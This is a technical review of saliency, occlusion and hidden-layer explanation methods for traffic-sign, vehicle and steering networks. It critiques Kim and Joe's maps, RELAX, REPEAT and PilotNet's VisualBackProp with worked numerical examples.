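The vehicle images come from the Image Processing Group's *Vehicle Image Database*. It contains 3,425 crops of vehicle rears and 3,900 crops without a vehicle, all from video of highways in Madrid, Brussels and Turin. The three sign datasets use the training images from the German benchmark.

Merging the 43 sign types into 7 groups cut the errors from about 717 to about 43. One of the merged groups contains all eight speed limits plus one other sign type, so the network no longer has to distinguish one speed limit from another. Stallkamp and colleagues had found that most classifiers in their competition confused signs mainly within such families, getting the shape right but the number or symbol wrong. They also reported that a simple linear classifier using precomputed edge features scored 95.68% on the official test set, well above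 the 43-class network's 90.86%. The maps for the 43 sign types therefore come from a rather weak classifier, and a better one might use different parts of a sign.

Even 90.86% may be too high, because Kim and Joe, unlike Stallkamp and colleagues, may not have kept the 30 photographs of each physical sign together when they split the data. They give the proportions of the split but not the procedure. Their test sets contain 7,842 and 2,556 images. Neither number is a multiple of 30, so in each dataset at least one sign's photographs must have been divided between the test set and the rest of the data.

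It is unclear from the arithmetic how many series this affected. If the program drew test images at random, a typical test image had about 23 photographs of the same sign in the training set. If it took them from the end of an ordered list, the overlap was probably small. The same doubt applies to the vehicle data, since the Image Processing Group included several differently cropped images of the same vehicle.

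Overlap between training and test images is common in driving data. *Evaluating Train-Test Data Leakage in Automotive Image Datasets* (2026) examined the standard splits of six datasets and found 4,513 almost identical pairs in the widely used KITTI dataset, corresponding to 25% of its test images. With such overlap, a saliency map may mark features of one memorised sign that the network would not use to recognise a new sign of the same type.

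### Two example images

Kim and Joe discuss two test images in detail, one with a vehicle and one without. In the non-vehicle image, the lower cells had much more influence than the upper ones. Blacking out any one of four cells changed the network's decision to "vehicle". Three of these cells lie side by side in the second row from the bottom, and the fourth is directly below the middle one. All four had very large hidden-layer distances. In the vehicle image, the middle and lower cells had the most influence, and the background at the top and left had little.

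The four cells are the best evidence in the example because, whatever their shading, blacking out any one of them changed the network's "non-vehicle" decision on this image. Kim and Joe hatch such cells on the map to separate them from cells that only have a large distance. They name none for the vehicle image, so the dark shading there shows that the hidden layer's output changed, but not that the decision depended on those cells.

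Their explanation of the pattern is less convincing. They argue that people recognise vehicles by the wheels at the bottom, so it makes sense for the network to use the bottom of the image. But the image without a vehicle has no wheels to cover. Blacking out a cell near the bottom adds a dark shape about where a tyre or the shadow under a car would be, and that shape may have made the network switch to "vehicle". Repeating the test with white or road-coloured patches would help distinguish the two explanations.

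Kim and Joe explain the influence of the centre of the vehicle image by saying that people recognise vehicles by the shape and colour of the body. But the network received only greyscale images, so it could not have used colour. Their mistake shows how easy it is to explain a plausible map by human habits, which are not evidence about the network.

### How closely the hidden layer follows the output

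Kim and Joe give three reasons for measuring the hidden layer. It has more values than the output layer (40 compared with 2 in the vehicle network). When there are only a few outputs, a change that strongly affects the rest of the network may barely affect them. And a large change in the hidden layer tends to come with a large change in the output.

The concern about unresponsive outputs is reasonable when the output is a probability. But measuring the logits would also avoid much of the problem, with the advantage that each logit belongs to a particular class.

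To support the claim that the two layers change together, Kim and Joe calculated a correlation for each test image between the hidden-layer distance and the change in the output. They define both quantities as averages over all the cells, but a correlation for one image makes sense only if it is calculated across that image's 64 cells. The correlation averaged about 0.7, and was highest for the 43 sign types (0.7668) and lowest for the 7 merged classes (0.5901). Individual images ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.95.

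A positive correlation is almost inevitable, because the hidden layer is the output layer's only input. But a correlation of 0.59 means that a straight-line relationship accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the output changes. The correlation is not higher partly because the distance counts all changes in the 40 values equally, including changes that have little effect on the output once the output weights are applied.

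The figure for the merged classes is probably low because the network was confident. It was right 99.45% of the time, so many of its outputs may have been too close to their limits to change much. Kim and Joe's other results weakly support this explanation. In all four datasets, images with a larger gap between the top two outputs tended to have a lower correlation between the layers, with coefficients from −0.08 to −0.34.

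The reasons are also in tension. If the hidden layer and the output agree closely, an analyst could just measure the output. If they disagree, the hidden layer may contain extra information, but someone still has to show that it is relevant to the decision.

For each image, Kim and Joe compared the largest distance among the cells that left the decision unchanged with the smallest distance among the cells that reversed it. If the first distance is larger, the map shades at least one cell that left the decision unchanged more darkly than one that reversed it. They published how this comparison correlates with other measures, but not how often such errors occurred, which would have helped.

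They also counted the decisive cells in each image and again reported only correlations. The count was strongly negatively correlated with the gap between the top two outputs, with coefficients between −0.815 and −0.908. Images with a small gap therefore tend to have more decisive cells, perhaps because almost any disturbance can change the classification. A hatched cell is more informative in an image with a large gap.

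### Earlier and stricter versions of the idea

The obvious alternative to this method is plain occlusion, which blacks out the same cells but measures the change in the output. Comparing the two would have needed no extra runs, because each of the 65 runs produces both an output and a hidden vector. Kim and Joe plot the output changes for their two example images, but they do not test whether hidden-layer maps are better than output maps. They also do not cite Zeiler and Fergus, who introduced occlusion with a grey square nine years earlier.

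Zeiler and Fergus had also compared hidden vectors before and after occlusion. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and calculated how every unit changed and whether the same units rose and fell in all five. In the fifth layer, the mismatch score was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, compared with 0.107 for random patches, so covering an eye or the nose had a fairly consistent effect from dog to dog. In the seventh layer, the last before the output, the scores were nearly the same, at about 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for random patches.

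Five photographs are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason for caution about the last hidden layer. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may distinguish between breeds. If the last hidden layer of a road-scene network is similar, its response to a patch may reveal little about which part of the object the patch covered. Euclidean distance makes this harder to check because it doesn't show which units' activations rose and which fell.

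Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, tested a related method more thoroughly. They hide random parts of the image with smooth masks, as RISE does, and compare the network's internal vector h for the full image with the vector h(k) for the image under mask k. The importance of pixel p is

R(p) = (1/N) Σ s(h, h(k)) × M(k, p)

where N is the number of masks, M(k, p) is the value of mask k at the pixel, from 0 for hidden to 1 for visible, and s is the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the vectors and not on their lengths. A pixel scores highly if the vector stays similar when the pixel is visible.

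They use 3,000 masks per image, about 46 times as many runs as Kim and Joe need. By their own formula, this keeps the error of R below about 0.03 with 99% probability, not below 0.01 as they write. The formula is N ≥ −ln(δ/2) / (2t²), where N is the number of masks, t is the error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Keeping the error below 0.01 with the same probability would take about 26,500 masks. *REPEAT* (2024) derives a new bound that lowers the number of masks required.

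Wickstrøm and colleagues also estimate the uncertainty at each pixel from how much the similarity varies between masks, and they found that removing uncertain pixels made the maps more faithful. RELAX did better than gradient-based methods both on numerical measures and in a study with human volunteers. Kim and Joe's fixed grid involves no random sampling, so there is no sampling error to estimate, but they still needed to check how much the map depends on the grid and the filling, and they did not.

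### The comparison with four other methods

Kim and Joe ran their method alongside SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and XCNN, which builds a heatmap generator into the network. They presented the maps for a small set of test images in one figure and judged them by eye. In most cases, the five methods marked different areas.

| Method | Kim and Joe's verdict |
|---|---|
| SHAP | Detailed, and separates evidence for and against a class, but two maps were entirely blue |
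| LIME | Poor on images this small, and no explanation at all for two of them |
| Grad-CAM | Smooth and mostly plausible, but in one image it marked a triangular sign above the round "30" sign |
| XCNN | Showed little more than the texture of the image |
| Their own | Meaningful results |

Kim and Joe's clearest test uses three speed limit signs. Every German limit in the dataset ends in 0, so the network has to tell them apart by the digits before it. On an "80" sign, a good map should mark the 8. Their method and SHAP met this standard on all three signs, and Grad-CAM met it on one. Because SHAP had failed on other images, they conclude that their own method performs well.

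The speed limit test is better than the rest of the comparison because the expected answer follows from the task. But it has only three images, and a method that marked the left or right half of the number at random would be right on all three one time in eight. The test is also valid only if the network uses the digits as a person would. The network classified about 92% of the speed limit test images correctly, so it must use something that distinguishes the limits, but that could be a small part of a digit or the overall width of the number.

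The Grad-CAM failure illustrates the same difficulty. If the network responded to the triangular sign, Grad-CAM marked it correctly and the map exposed a fault in the network, but if the network used only the round sign, the map was wrong. Blacking out each sign in turn and recording the class would have helped to determine which was the case. Kim and Joe instead treat the map as a failure because it does not show what a person would look at.

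### The two uses Kim and Joe propose

One proposed use of the method is to check whether a network deserves trust. An engineer would run it on images that contain both an object and a background. Kim and Joe would regard the network as credible if the object had much more influence than the background.

Kim and Joe do not define "much more", and the way the benchmark crops its images makes a fair threshold hard to choose. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which publishes the benchmark, leaves a border of 10% around each sign, or at least 5 pixels. For a large sign, the image is therefore 1.2 times as wide and as high as the sign, so the sign's box fills 1/1.44, or about 69%, of the area. A map with equal shading everywhere would already assign 69% of the influence to the sign's box. A fairer measure would compare the average distance for cells inside the box with the average for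 cells outside it. The annotation files give the position of each sign, so Kim and Joe could have calculated this for all 7,842 test images.

The other proposed use is to investigate an accident, for instance when a network has labelled a vehicle "non-vehicle". Investigators would need the exact image and network from the time of the crash. The published maps would be a poor guide here, because the shading shows how far the hidden layer moved but not in which direction. A dark cell could contain the feature that misled the network or the best evidence that a vehicle was there. To tell these apart, investigators would have to check whether blacking out the cell raises or lowers the logit for "vehicle".

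## What a distance in the last hidden layer can reveal

The shading in Kim and Joe's maps shows how far the activations in the last hidden layer moved when a patch of the image turned black. Whether that movement affected the decision depends on its direction and on the output layer's weights, and the distance includes neither. Anyone who can read the hidden layer can usually read those weights too, so the effect on the decision is easy to check.

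### The part of a change that reaches the decision

Suppose that a network assigns an image to class a, and that class b is the closest rival. The margin is the gap between their logits:

m = z(a) − z(b) = (w(a) − w(b)) · h + constant

Here w(a) and w(b) are the rows of the output weights for the two classes, and the constant is the difference between their biases. The decision flips from a to b when m falls below 0. If covering a patch changes the hidden vector from h to h + d, the constant cancels:

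change in m = (w(a) − w(b)) · d

A made-up network with three hidden units shows what can go wrong. Let a be "vehicle" and b "non-vehicle", with w(a) − w(b) = (1, −1, 0) and no bias. An image of a van gives h = (3, 1, 2), so the margin is 3 − 1 = 2.

| Patch covered | Hidden vector | Distance | Margin | Decision | Shading on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | – | 2 | Vehicle | – |
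| Sky | (3, 1, 5) | 3 | 2 | Vehicle | 75% |
| Wheels | (2, 2.2, 2) | 1.56 | −0.2 | Non-vehicle | 39% |

Covering the sky changes only the third unit, which doesn't affect the choice between these two classes. Yet the sky is almost twice as dark as the wheels on the map. An engineer might wrongly conclude that the network relies on the sky for this decision and collect photographs of vans under cloud. Kim and Joe hatch the cells that flip the decision when covered, which would draw attention to the wheels here. But if covering the wheels had lowered the margin to 0.1 instead of −0.2, there would be no hatching, and nothing on the map would show that the wheels affect this decision more than the sky does.

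The distance D does set a limit on the effect:

|change in m| ≤ |w(a) − w(b)| × D

A patch can therefore flip the decision from a to b on its own only if it moves the hidden vector by a distance D of at least r = m / |w(a) − w(b)|. In the example, r = 2 / √2 ≈ 1.41. The wheels flip the decision at D = 1.56, just above this minimum, because nearly all of their movement is in the direction of w(b) − w(a). With more than two classes, r is the smallest value of m / |w(a) − w(b)| over all rival classes b.

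Dividing each distance by r, instead of by the largest distance in the image, would make the shading more useful. In any image, a value below 1 would then mean that the patch alone cannot change the decision, while a value above 1 would not show whether it can.

Kim and Joe's results are broadly consistent with this limit. For images with at least one decisive cell, they recorded the smallest distance that changed the decision. The correlation between this distance and the gap between the top two outputs was 0.87 in the two-class network and between 0.34 and 0.43 in the three sign networks. With two classes, there is only one weight difference, so r is proportional to the margin. With more classes, r also depends on which rival class is closest and on its weights, so the correlation should be weaker.

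### Directions that the output layer ignores

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a change d in the last hidden layer leaves every probability unchanged if d is perpendicular to the weight difference w(a) − w(b) for every pair of classes a and b. With C classes, these weight differences span at most C − 1 dimensions. Movement in any remaining dimension has no effect on the classification, however large it is.

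Kim and Joe report that their vehicle network has a hidden layer of 40 units. They describe one network design for all four datasets, so the table uses 40 units for the sign networks too, which is an assumption. The last column gives the average share of a change's squared length that would count if the change were in a random direction.

| Classes | Dimensions that can affect the probabilities | Idle dimensions | Share of a random change that counts |
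|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39 | 2.5% |
| 7 | 6 | 34 | 15% |
| 8 | 7 | 33 | 17.5% |
| 43 | 40 | Generally none | 100% |

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) proves that a version of the same geometry applies to language models that choose among four answers. At most 4 of the 2,047 to 4,095 dimensions considered affect the answers' scores, so a large internal change can leave the choice almost unchanged.

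Even in the case marked "Generally none" in the last row, an output layer with 43 classes may respond strongly to movement in a few directions and very weakly in the others. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, sorts the directions by strength. It factors the weights as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are directions in the hidden layer and the numbers in Σ, the singular values, measure how strongly the logits respond to each. A movement of length 1 shifts the vector of logits by 5 along a direction with singular value 5, but by only 0.01 along one with singular value 0.01, which is idle for practical purposes.

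*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) uses this decomposition on linear output layers attached to vision transformers. The procedure keeps only the k strongest directions of the feature vector and runs the original output layer on the result. On a traffic sign network, the same test would show how many of the 40 dimensions its decisions need in practice. An analysis of the probabilities would first subtract the average row of W from every row, to remove shifts that affect all the logits equally.

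Training also shapes the hidden layer, so the number of idle dimensions does not show how much the vectors move in them. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a two-class network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The features in its last hidden layer had rank 2, so the vectors all lay in a single plane. If the vectors for covered images stayed in such a plane, they would use only one idle direction, even in a layer with dozens. But an image with a black square differs from the training images, and its vector may leave the plane.

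For a two-class network, one dot product per patch settles the question. The share of the squared movement that counts is

share = ( (w(a) − w(b)) · d )² / ( |w(a) − w(b)|² × |d|² )

In the example, the figure is 0 for the sky and over 99% for the wheels. Kim and Joe did not publish it for their maps, so their paper doesn't show how often those maps have the same error.

The correlations between the hidden layer and the output give only indirect evidence. If the changes pointed in random directions, the correlation should be lowest with two classes and highest with 43. It was highest with 43 but lowest with seven, so the number of classes only partly explains the results. The seven-class network's confidence may be one reason for this, and the two-class network's small number of active directions may be another.

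A correlation is a poor measure of idle movement. If 90% of the change were idle for every cell, the distance and the change in the margin would still be perfectly correlated.

### Would logits do as well?

The best argument for measuring the hidden layer is that probabilities saturate, barely responding to a patch when the network is confident. Logits avoid this problem, and an analyst can recover their differences even from the probabilities. With softmax,

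z(a) − z(b) = ln( p(a) / p(b) )

This works as long as the computer stores enough digits, and it needs no access to the network's internals.

It matters which logits the analyst follows. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) compares maps based on single logits with maps based on probabilities. For a photograph of elephants, the three highest-scoring classes were all types of elephant. Their logit maps looked similar because mostly the same features support all three. The probability maps differed and showed that the ears were crucial to the choice between the types. But a probability map is ambiguous too, because the probability of a class can fall when there is less evidence for that class or when there is more for another.

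The difference between two logits avoids both problems, because it compares two named classes and doesn't saturate. On a speed limit sign, the logit for "80" may respond to the red rim as well as to the digits. Since the rim supports "30" just as much, its contribution should largely cancel out of z(80) − z(30), leaving whatever distinguishes the two limits.

Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs, then plotted how far the feature vectors moved in the first and seventh layers alongside the probability of the correct label. In the seventh layer, the last before the output, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the shift or enlargement, while the output stayed stable. The hidden vector of a working network can thus move steadily without much effect on the classification. The plots don't show whether the movement barely changed the logit differences or changed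 them while the probability was saturated. Plotting those differences would have separated the two explanations.

The margin is therefore a better measure than the distance for explaining a classification the network has already made. It shows whether a patch supports or opposes the label, and the decision changes where the margin crosses zero.

### Explaining a representation without choosing a class

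There is a stronger case for measuring distance in the last hidden layer when the network has no output classes yet. Engineers can train a network on unlabelled images and attach output layers for particular tasks later, so at first there are no logits to compare. One hidden layer can also serve several output layers, and a direction that has no effect on one may affect another. The third unit in the example has no effect on "vehicle" or "non-vehicle", but it might be decisive for a second output layer that classifies the weather.

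Zeiler and Fergus's experiment with dog faces needs no class either. If ε(i) is the change in the feature vector of photograph i after they covered, say, the left eye, their mismatch score is based on

Δ = Σ H( sign ε(i), sign ε(j) )

where the sum runs over pairs of photographs and H is the number of positions at which two lists of signs differ. This measure keeps a rough record of direction and discards size, whereas Euclidean distance does the reverse. The small difference they found in the seventh layer between face parts and random patches is well within the spread of the scores. The same test on a road-scene network could cover the left rear wheel in several pictures of vans and check whether the same units rise and fall.

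RELAX, a random-masking method introduced by Wickstrøm and colleagues, produces a full map for a representation. In one example, they compared three networks of the same design on a photograph of two birds. One network had been trained with labels and the other two, SimCLR and SwAV, without them. All three maps highlighted the bird in the foreground, but SimCLR's put little emphasis on the one in the background. Two networks with similar test scores could differ in this way without anyone noticing, and in a road scene the object in the background might be a pedestrian.

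Wickstrøm and colleagues chose cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, partly because earlier work suggests that most of the meaning is in the angle between them, and partly because the measure has no settings to tune. But cosine similarity does not solve the problem with the sky. In the three-unit example, the cosine similarity between the original vector and the covered one is 0.904 for the sky and 0.910 for the wheels, so covering the sky still appears to change the image slightly more than covering the wheels.

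Because cosine similarity ignores length, it can also miss changes that matter. If covering a patch halved every hidden value, from (3, 1, 2) to (1.5, 0.5, 1), the cosine similarity would be exactly 1, the same as if the values had not changed, but the margin would fall from 2 to 1 and the probability of "vehicle" from 88% to 73%.

RELAX beat gradient methods in tests on ordinary photographs. For the network trained with labels, the pixel RELAX ranked most important lay on an object in 72.6% of images from the PASCAL VOC collection, compared with 67.1% for the best gradient method. Thirteen volunteers also chose their preferred map for each of ten images, and 108 of the 130 votes went to RELAX or a filtered version of it. But the gradient methods were weak baselines, because Wickstrøm and colleagues combined many hidden units into one map by averaging their signed gradients, which lets opposite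 effects cancel. Signed changes also cancel in the three-unit example, where covering the wheels changes the units by −1, 1.2 and 0. The average change is only 0.07, even though the decision flips.

In the version of RELAX that Wickstrøm and colleagues ran, the importance R(p) is the average similarity over all masks, weighted by how visible each mask leaves the pixel. A pixel's uncertainty is essentially the spread around that average:

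U(p) = Σ M(k, p) × ( s(h, h(k)) − R(p) )² / Σ M(k, p)

The filtered version, U-RELAX, sets the importance to zero wherever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, such as the median for that image. Filtering raised the faithfulness score from 18.3 to 23.6 for the network trained with labels and from 20.2 to 22.9 for SimCLR, but lowered it from 21.3 to 18.3 for SwAV. Wickstrøm and colleagues calculated these scores with AlexNet, an older classifier, not the networks the maps were supposed to explain. The scores therefore show whether the marked pixels matter to AlexNet, which is at best weak evidence about the other three networks.

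In *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm and three co-authors distinguish variation in a pixel's score from uncertainty about whether the pixel matters. If pixels scoring above 2 count as important, a pixel with a score of 5.6 ± 1.2 is almost certainly important, although its exact score is unclear. Their method makes ten RELAX maps, each with fresh masks. In each map, a pixel passes if its score reaches the map's average. If p is the share of maps in which it passes, the uncertainty is p(1 − p). This is 0 for a pixel that always passes and peaks at 0.25 for one that passes in half the maps.

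Before averaging, however, their full formula multiplies each pass by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the map. A pixel that passes all ten times with half the highest score then has p = 0.5 and the greatest possible uncertainty. This partly brings back the confusion the method was designed to remove. How much this matters depends on how widely the scores vary within a map.

REPEAT nevertheless performed well in its authors' tests. Uncertainty maps should be more scattered for a network with random weights than for a trained one, and REPEAT was the only method tested for which they were. The authors also checked whether the uncertainty was higher for satellite images than for everyday photographs, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. With ResNet50, REPEAT scored 1.000 and RELAX 0.000. RELAX's score means that its uncertainty separated the two kinds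 of image almost perfectly, but was lower for the unfamiliar ones. Satellite images are also very easy to tell from street-level photographs, so the result says little about subtler changes, such as a new country or a wet road. (Distances between different images can serve as an alarm for unfamiliar scenes, but that is a separate use from comparing an image with its own covered copy.)

In the three-unit example, neither uncertainty estimate would show whether the sky affects the label "vehicle", because both measure how much the result varies from one random mask to another. If hiding the sky reliably moves the hidden vector, the sky will score highly in every map. An analyst can then be confident that the sky matters to the representation, but not that it matters to the label.

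### Contributions that add up to the score

The output weights also allow the margin to be divided exactly among the hidden units. In the example, the three units contribute 3 × 1, 1 × (−1) and 2 × 0, which add up to the margin of 2. Covering the wheels changes these contributions by −1, −1.2 and 0, which add up to the fall of 2.2 in the margin. Euclidean distances cannot be used this way, because their sum (4.56 for the sky and the wheels) has no meaning for the decision.

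Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, make a similar sum a requirement for saliency maps. They call it conservativeness. Their networks assign a class to every pixel of a road scene, so each output pixel (r, s) has its own logit y(r, s) for each class. If L(i, j, r, s) is the contribution of position (i, j) to that logit, they require

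Σ L(i, j, r, s) = y(r, s), summed over all positions (i, j)

Grad-CAM's values may not add up to the logit, because it averages the gradient over the whole feature map. Suppose a feature map has the values 3 and 4 at two positions, and the logit is 2 times the first value plus 0 times the second. The logit is 6, all from the first position. Grad-CAM averages the gradients 2 and 0 to get 1, and assigns 3 to the first position and 4 to the second. These add up to 7 instead of 6, and the position with no influence gets the larger share. Multiplying each value by its own gradient gives the correct result, 6 and 0.

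Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues saw the effect on a real road image. When they applied a version of Grad-CAM for segmentation to the class "road marks", nearly every pixel appeared to contribute. Using a separate gradient for each position gave a more sensible map. They caution that a map can look sensible even if its total is wrong, and that even this version is not exact in general for networks like theirs. Three other variants of class activation mapping also failed the requirement.

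The requirement is useful but weak, because a map that spread the logit evenly over every position would satisfy it without showing which positions mattered. The requirement also does not make maps from different networks fully comparable, because separately trained networks can produce logits on different scales.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues compared networks to find out what a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light, adds to road segmentation. They trained the same U-Net design on images with 1, 3 and 25 bands, mostly in the near infrared. The table gives the intersection over union (the overlap between the predicted and correct areas) for each class, as a percentage.

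| Bands | Road | Road marks | Vegetation | Sky | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.75 | 91.04 | 89.34 | 91.94 | 70.29 |
| 3 | 98.48 | 93.24 | 91.90 | 92.86 | 77.23 |
| 25 | 98.11 | 89.27 | 94.12 | 92.00 | 80.94 |

They judged the saliency maps unreliable for explaining these differences, so they examined the last layer's activations and weights directly. Just before the output, each pixel has a vector h of 32 values. The final layer computes each of the pixel's five logits as a weighted sum of these values plus a bias, or z = Wh + b. With softmax over five classes, the probabilities depend on at most 4 dimensions of this 32-dimensional space.

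In the 1-band network, and to a lesser extent in the 3-band one, a feature that strongly supports "road" was also wrongly active on some vegetation. The 25-band network's main feature for road marks had blurred edges but, unlike its counterparts in the other two networks, was not falsely active outside the pavement. This fits the scores, where the 25-band network did best on vegetation and worst on road marks.

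The extra bands may not have been responsible, because the 25-band images, unlike the other two sets, had also been normalised. Normalisation divides each pixel's values by their sum, which removes differences in overall brightness. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues attribute the blurred edges to this step, which also helps the network treat sunlit and shaded areas alike.

Matching features across the three networks is also difficult. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues paired the features whose output weights were most correlated. Each feature has only five weights, one per class, and there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs between any two of the networks, so some high correlations will occur by chance. A close match shows that two networks use the paired features for the same classes, but the features may still respond to different things in the image.

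Reading the last hidden layer gives exact contributions to each logit, but it does not show which parts of the camera image produced the activations. Covering part of the image shows this, and the output weights can then separate the changes in activation that affect the decision from those that do not. For Kim and Joe's networks, combining the two methods would take one extra multiplication by the output weights for each blacked-out cell.

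## Which parts of the road steering networks respond to

The output of a steering network is often a single number, the inverse turning radius

u = 1/r

where r is the radius, in metres, of the curve the car should follow. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives u = 0.02 and a straight road gives 0, with opposite signs for left and right. If the output layer computes u = w · h + b from the last hidden layer h, only movement along the direction w affects the steering, as in a classifier with two classes. Other networks put out a whole path, and the analyst then has to decide how to turn a change of path into a number.

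### PilotNet's maps

PilotNet is an experimental Nvidia network that steered a test car using images from one front-facing camera. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It learned from road images paired with a human driver's steering.

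To make a saliency map, a program averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer. It scales the deepest map up to the size of the previous layer's map and multiplies the two, position by position. It repeats these steps with each earlier layer's map until the result is as large as the input image, then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the deepest averaged map has two positions, with values 0 and 2, and the next shallower map has four, with values 3, 1, 1 and 4. Scaling up the deep map gives 0, 0, 2, 2. Multiplying the two maps gives 0, 0, 2, 8, which rescales to 0, 0, 0.25, 1. The shallow layer responded strongly at the first position, perhaps to the edge of a cloud, but that response disappears because the deep layer did not respond there. Deep layers have lower resolution but should contain less irrelevant detail, so the multiplication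 uses them to filter the sharper shallow layers.

*VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes this method in full. The method needs no extra run of the network and takes less computation than an ordinary run. On a laptop graphics card, one map took 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, so engineers could watch the maps while the car drove.

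The 2017 maps marked lane lines, the lower parts of cars and, on a road without markings, the grass at the edge. They did not mark a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. *VisualBackProp* shows similar maps for two other steering networks, trained on 190,000 images from the Udacity driving dataset. When the left lane line disappeared between two consecutive frames, the map marked the right line instead. *Deep Steering* (2017) used a variant that also adds the maps together, and found lane markings, nearby vehicles and the silhouette of a valley. The silhouette may help predict where the road bends, or it may be a shortcut, and the map can't show which.

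A more basic limitation is that the method does not use the fully connected layers, which turn the feature maps into a steering command. Replacing the weights in those layers with random numbers would make the car steer erratically but leave the method's map unchanged.

Bojarski and colleagues do offer a mathematical justification, but it stops at the last convolutional layer. They define the contribution of a pixel X to that layer as

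φ(X) = γ(X) × Σ Π [ a / (a + b) ] × w

where γ(X) is the pixel's value, the sum runs over all paths from the pixel to the layer, and the product runs over the connections on each path. Here w is the weight of a connection, and a and b are the activation and bias of the unit it leads to. They prove that their method instead computes

c × γ(X) × Σ Π a

with c a constant. The weights have dropped out. They argue that the difference is small in practice because small filters create few paths. But having few paths does not make the weights equal, and a connection with a weight of zero contributes nothing to φ while still counting in the map. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls the method a heuristic, which seems right.

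### Shifting the marked parts of the image

In the 2017 study, Bojarski and colleagues then tested whether the marked objects control the steering. They selected every pixel where the map exceeded a threshold, then widened the selection by 30 pixels because each deep unit responds to a large area. They recorded how u changed when they shifted only the selected pixels sideways, only the remaining background, or the whole image. For each size of shift, they took the median change over 200 images.

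Shifting the marked objects changed the steering linearly, by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The study plots the three curves but does not state their slopes.

The shift test is much better evidence than the feature maps alone, because it measures the steering command and could have contradicted the maps. If PilotNet had steered by the skyline while its feature maps responded strongly to lane lines, the maps would have looked just as sensible, but shifting the lane lines would have had little effect on the steering. Shifting also suits the task better than blacking out, because correct steering depends on where a lane line is, and moving the line tests whether the steering follows its position.

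Shifting the whole image is a useful baseline partly because PilotNet was trained to respond strongly to such shifts. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team added training images in which every pixel was moved left or right by the same amount, and paired them with corrected steering. These images imitated a car pointing slightly the wrong way. The new finding is that the marked region accounts for most of the network's response to a shift of the whole image.

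The size of that region is a problem, though. Early versions of PilotNet took images of 209 by 65 pixels. If the 30 pixels refer to images of that size, a single marked pixel in the middle grows into an area of up to 61 by 61 pixels, almost the full height of the image. The areas around a few lane markings could then cover most of the road and leave little background to shift. The team reports only that it chose the amount of widening empirically, not what share of the image the selection covered. Shifting a randomly placed region of the same size would have shown how much of the effect was due to area. Moving part of an image also creates a discontinuity along the boundary, and the network may respond to that.

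### How PilotNet's developers caught it cheating

By 2020, PilotNet predicted paths instead of a steering value, and could steer on highways for about 500 km on average before a person had to take over. It predicted seven paths at once, for manoeuvres such as staying in lane or taking an exit, each from its own set of fully connected layers. The monitor in the car still displayed a saliency map, but the map depended only on the shared layers before those sets, so it could not show which parts of the road mattered to which path.

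The team's most serious fault emerged another way. They tested new versions in a simulator that replayed recorded video and warped each frame to show the view from the simulated car's position. The warping assumed a flat world, so it distorted lampposts and anything else above the road. In mid-2019, simulator scores kept rising, but driving on real roads became less stable.

Networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator on recordings where the human driver had changed lanes. This was the clue that the networks were using the distortions to infer the human driver's path. Some of the distortions were too subtle for people to see.

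To measure the fault, Bojarski and colleagues recorded the same highway twice, with a person driving near the left edge of the lane and then near the right edge. A network that uses the road should drive along the same line in both simulations. Their score is

score = ½ × | (y(L) − y(avg)) / h(L) + (y(R) − y(avg)) / h(R) | × 100%

where y(L) and y(R) are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the two simulations, y(avg) is the mean of the two, and h(L) and h(R) are the human's distances. If the human drove 1 metre to either side and the network followed by half a metre, the score is 50%. Networks trained to copy human paths often scored above 50%. When the team used lane centres marked by people as the training target instead, the score fell below 5%, and the cars drove well on real roads.

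The team lists its visualisation tools among the ways to find hidden bugs, but does not say they found this one. The bug would have been hard to find with a saliency map, because the distortions could lie on the same objects a driver would use. A bright patch on the road edge would look right whether the network was using the edge's position or the way the warping had altered its pixels.

### Attention compared with influence

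Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built an attention map into the steering network. Their network turns an 80 by 160 pixel image into a 10 by 20 grid of features. An attention component gives each of the 200 positions a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplies the features by these weights before the later layers use them. The weights, enlarged to the size of the image, form the map.

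Kim and Canny then tested which parts of the attention map affected the steering prediction. They scattered 500 random points over the image, more densely where attention was high, and clustered them into regions. They masked each region in turn and kept only those whose removal made the prediction worse.

| Dataset | Frames | Hours | Test error without attention | Test error with attention | Regions discarded |
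|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 522,434 | 7 | 2.54° | 2.44–2.56° | 62% |
| Hyundai research centre | 80,180 | 1 | 1.27° | 1.18–1.25° | 58% |
| Udacity | 650,690 | 8 | 4.12° | 4.15–4.19° | Not reported |

Attention barely changed the accuracy, but more than half of the regions it highlighted in the first two datasets had no measured effect on the prediction. Kim and Canny suggest that attention has to select everything that might be relevant, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and that the later layers then determine which regions affect the prediction.

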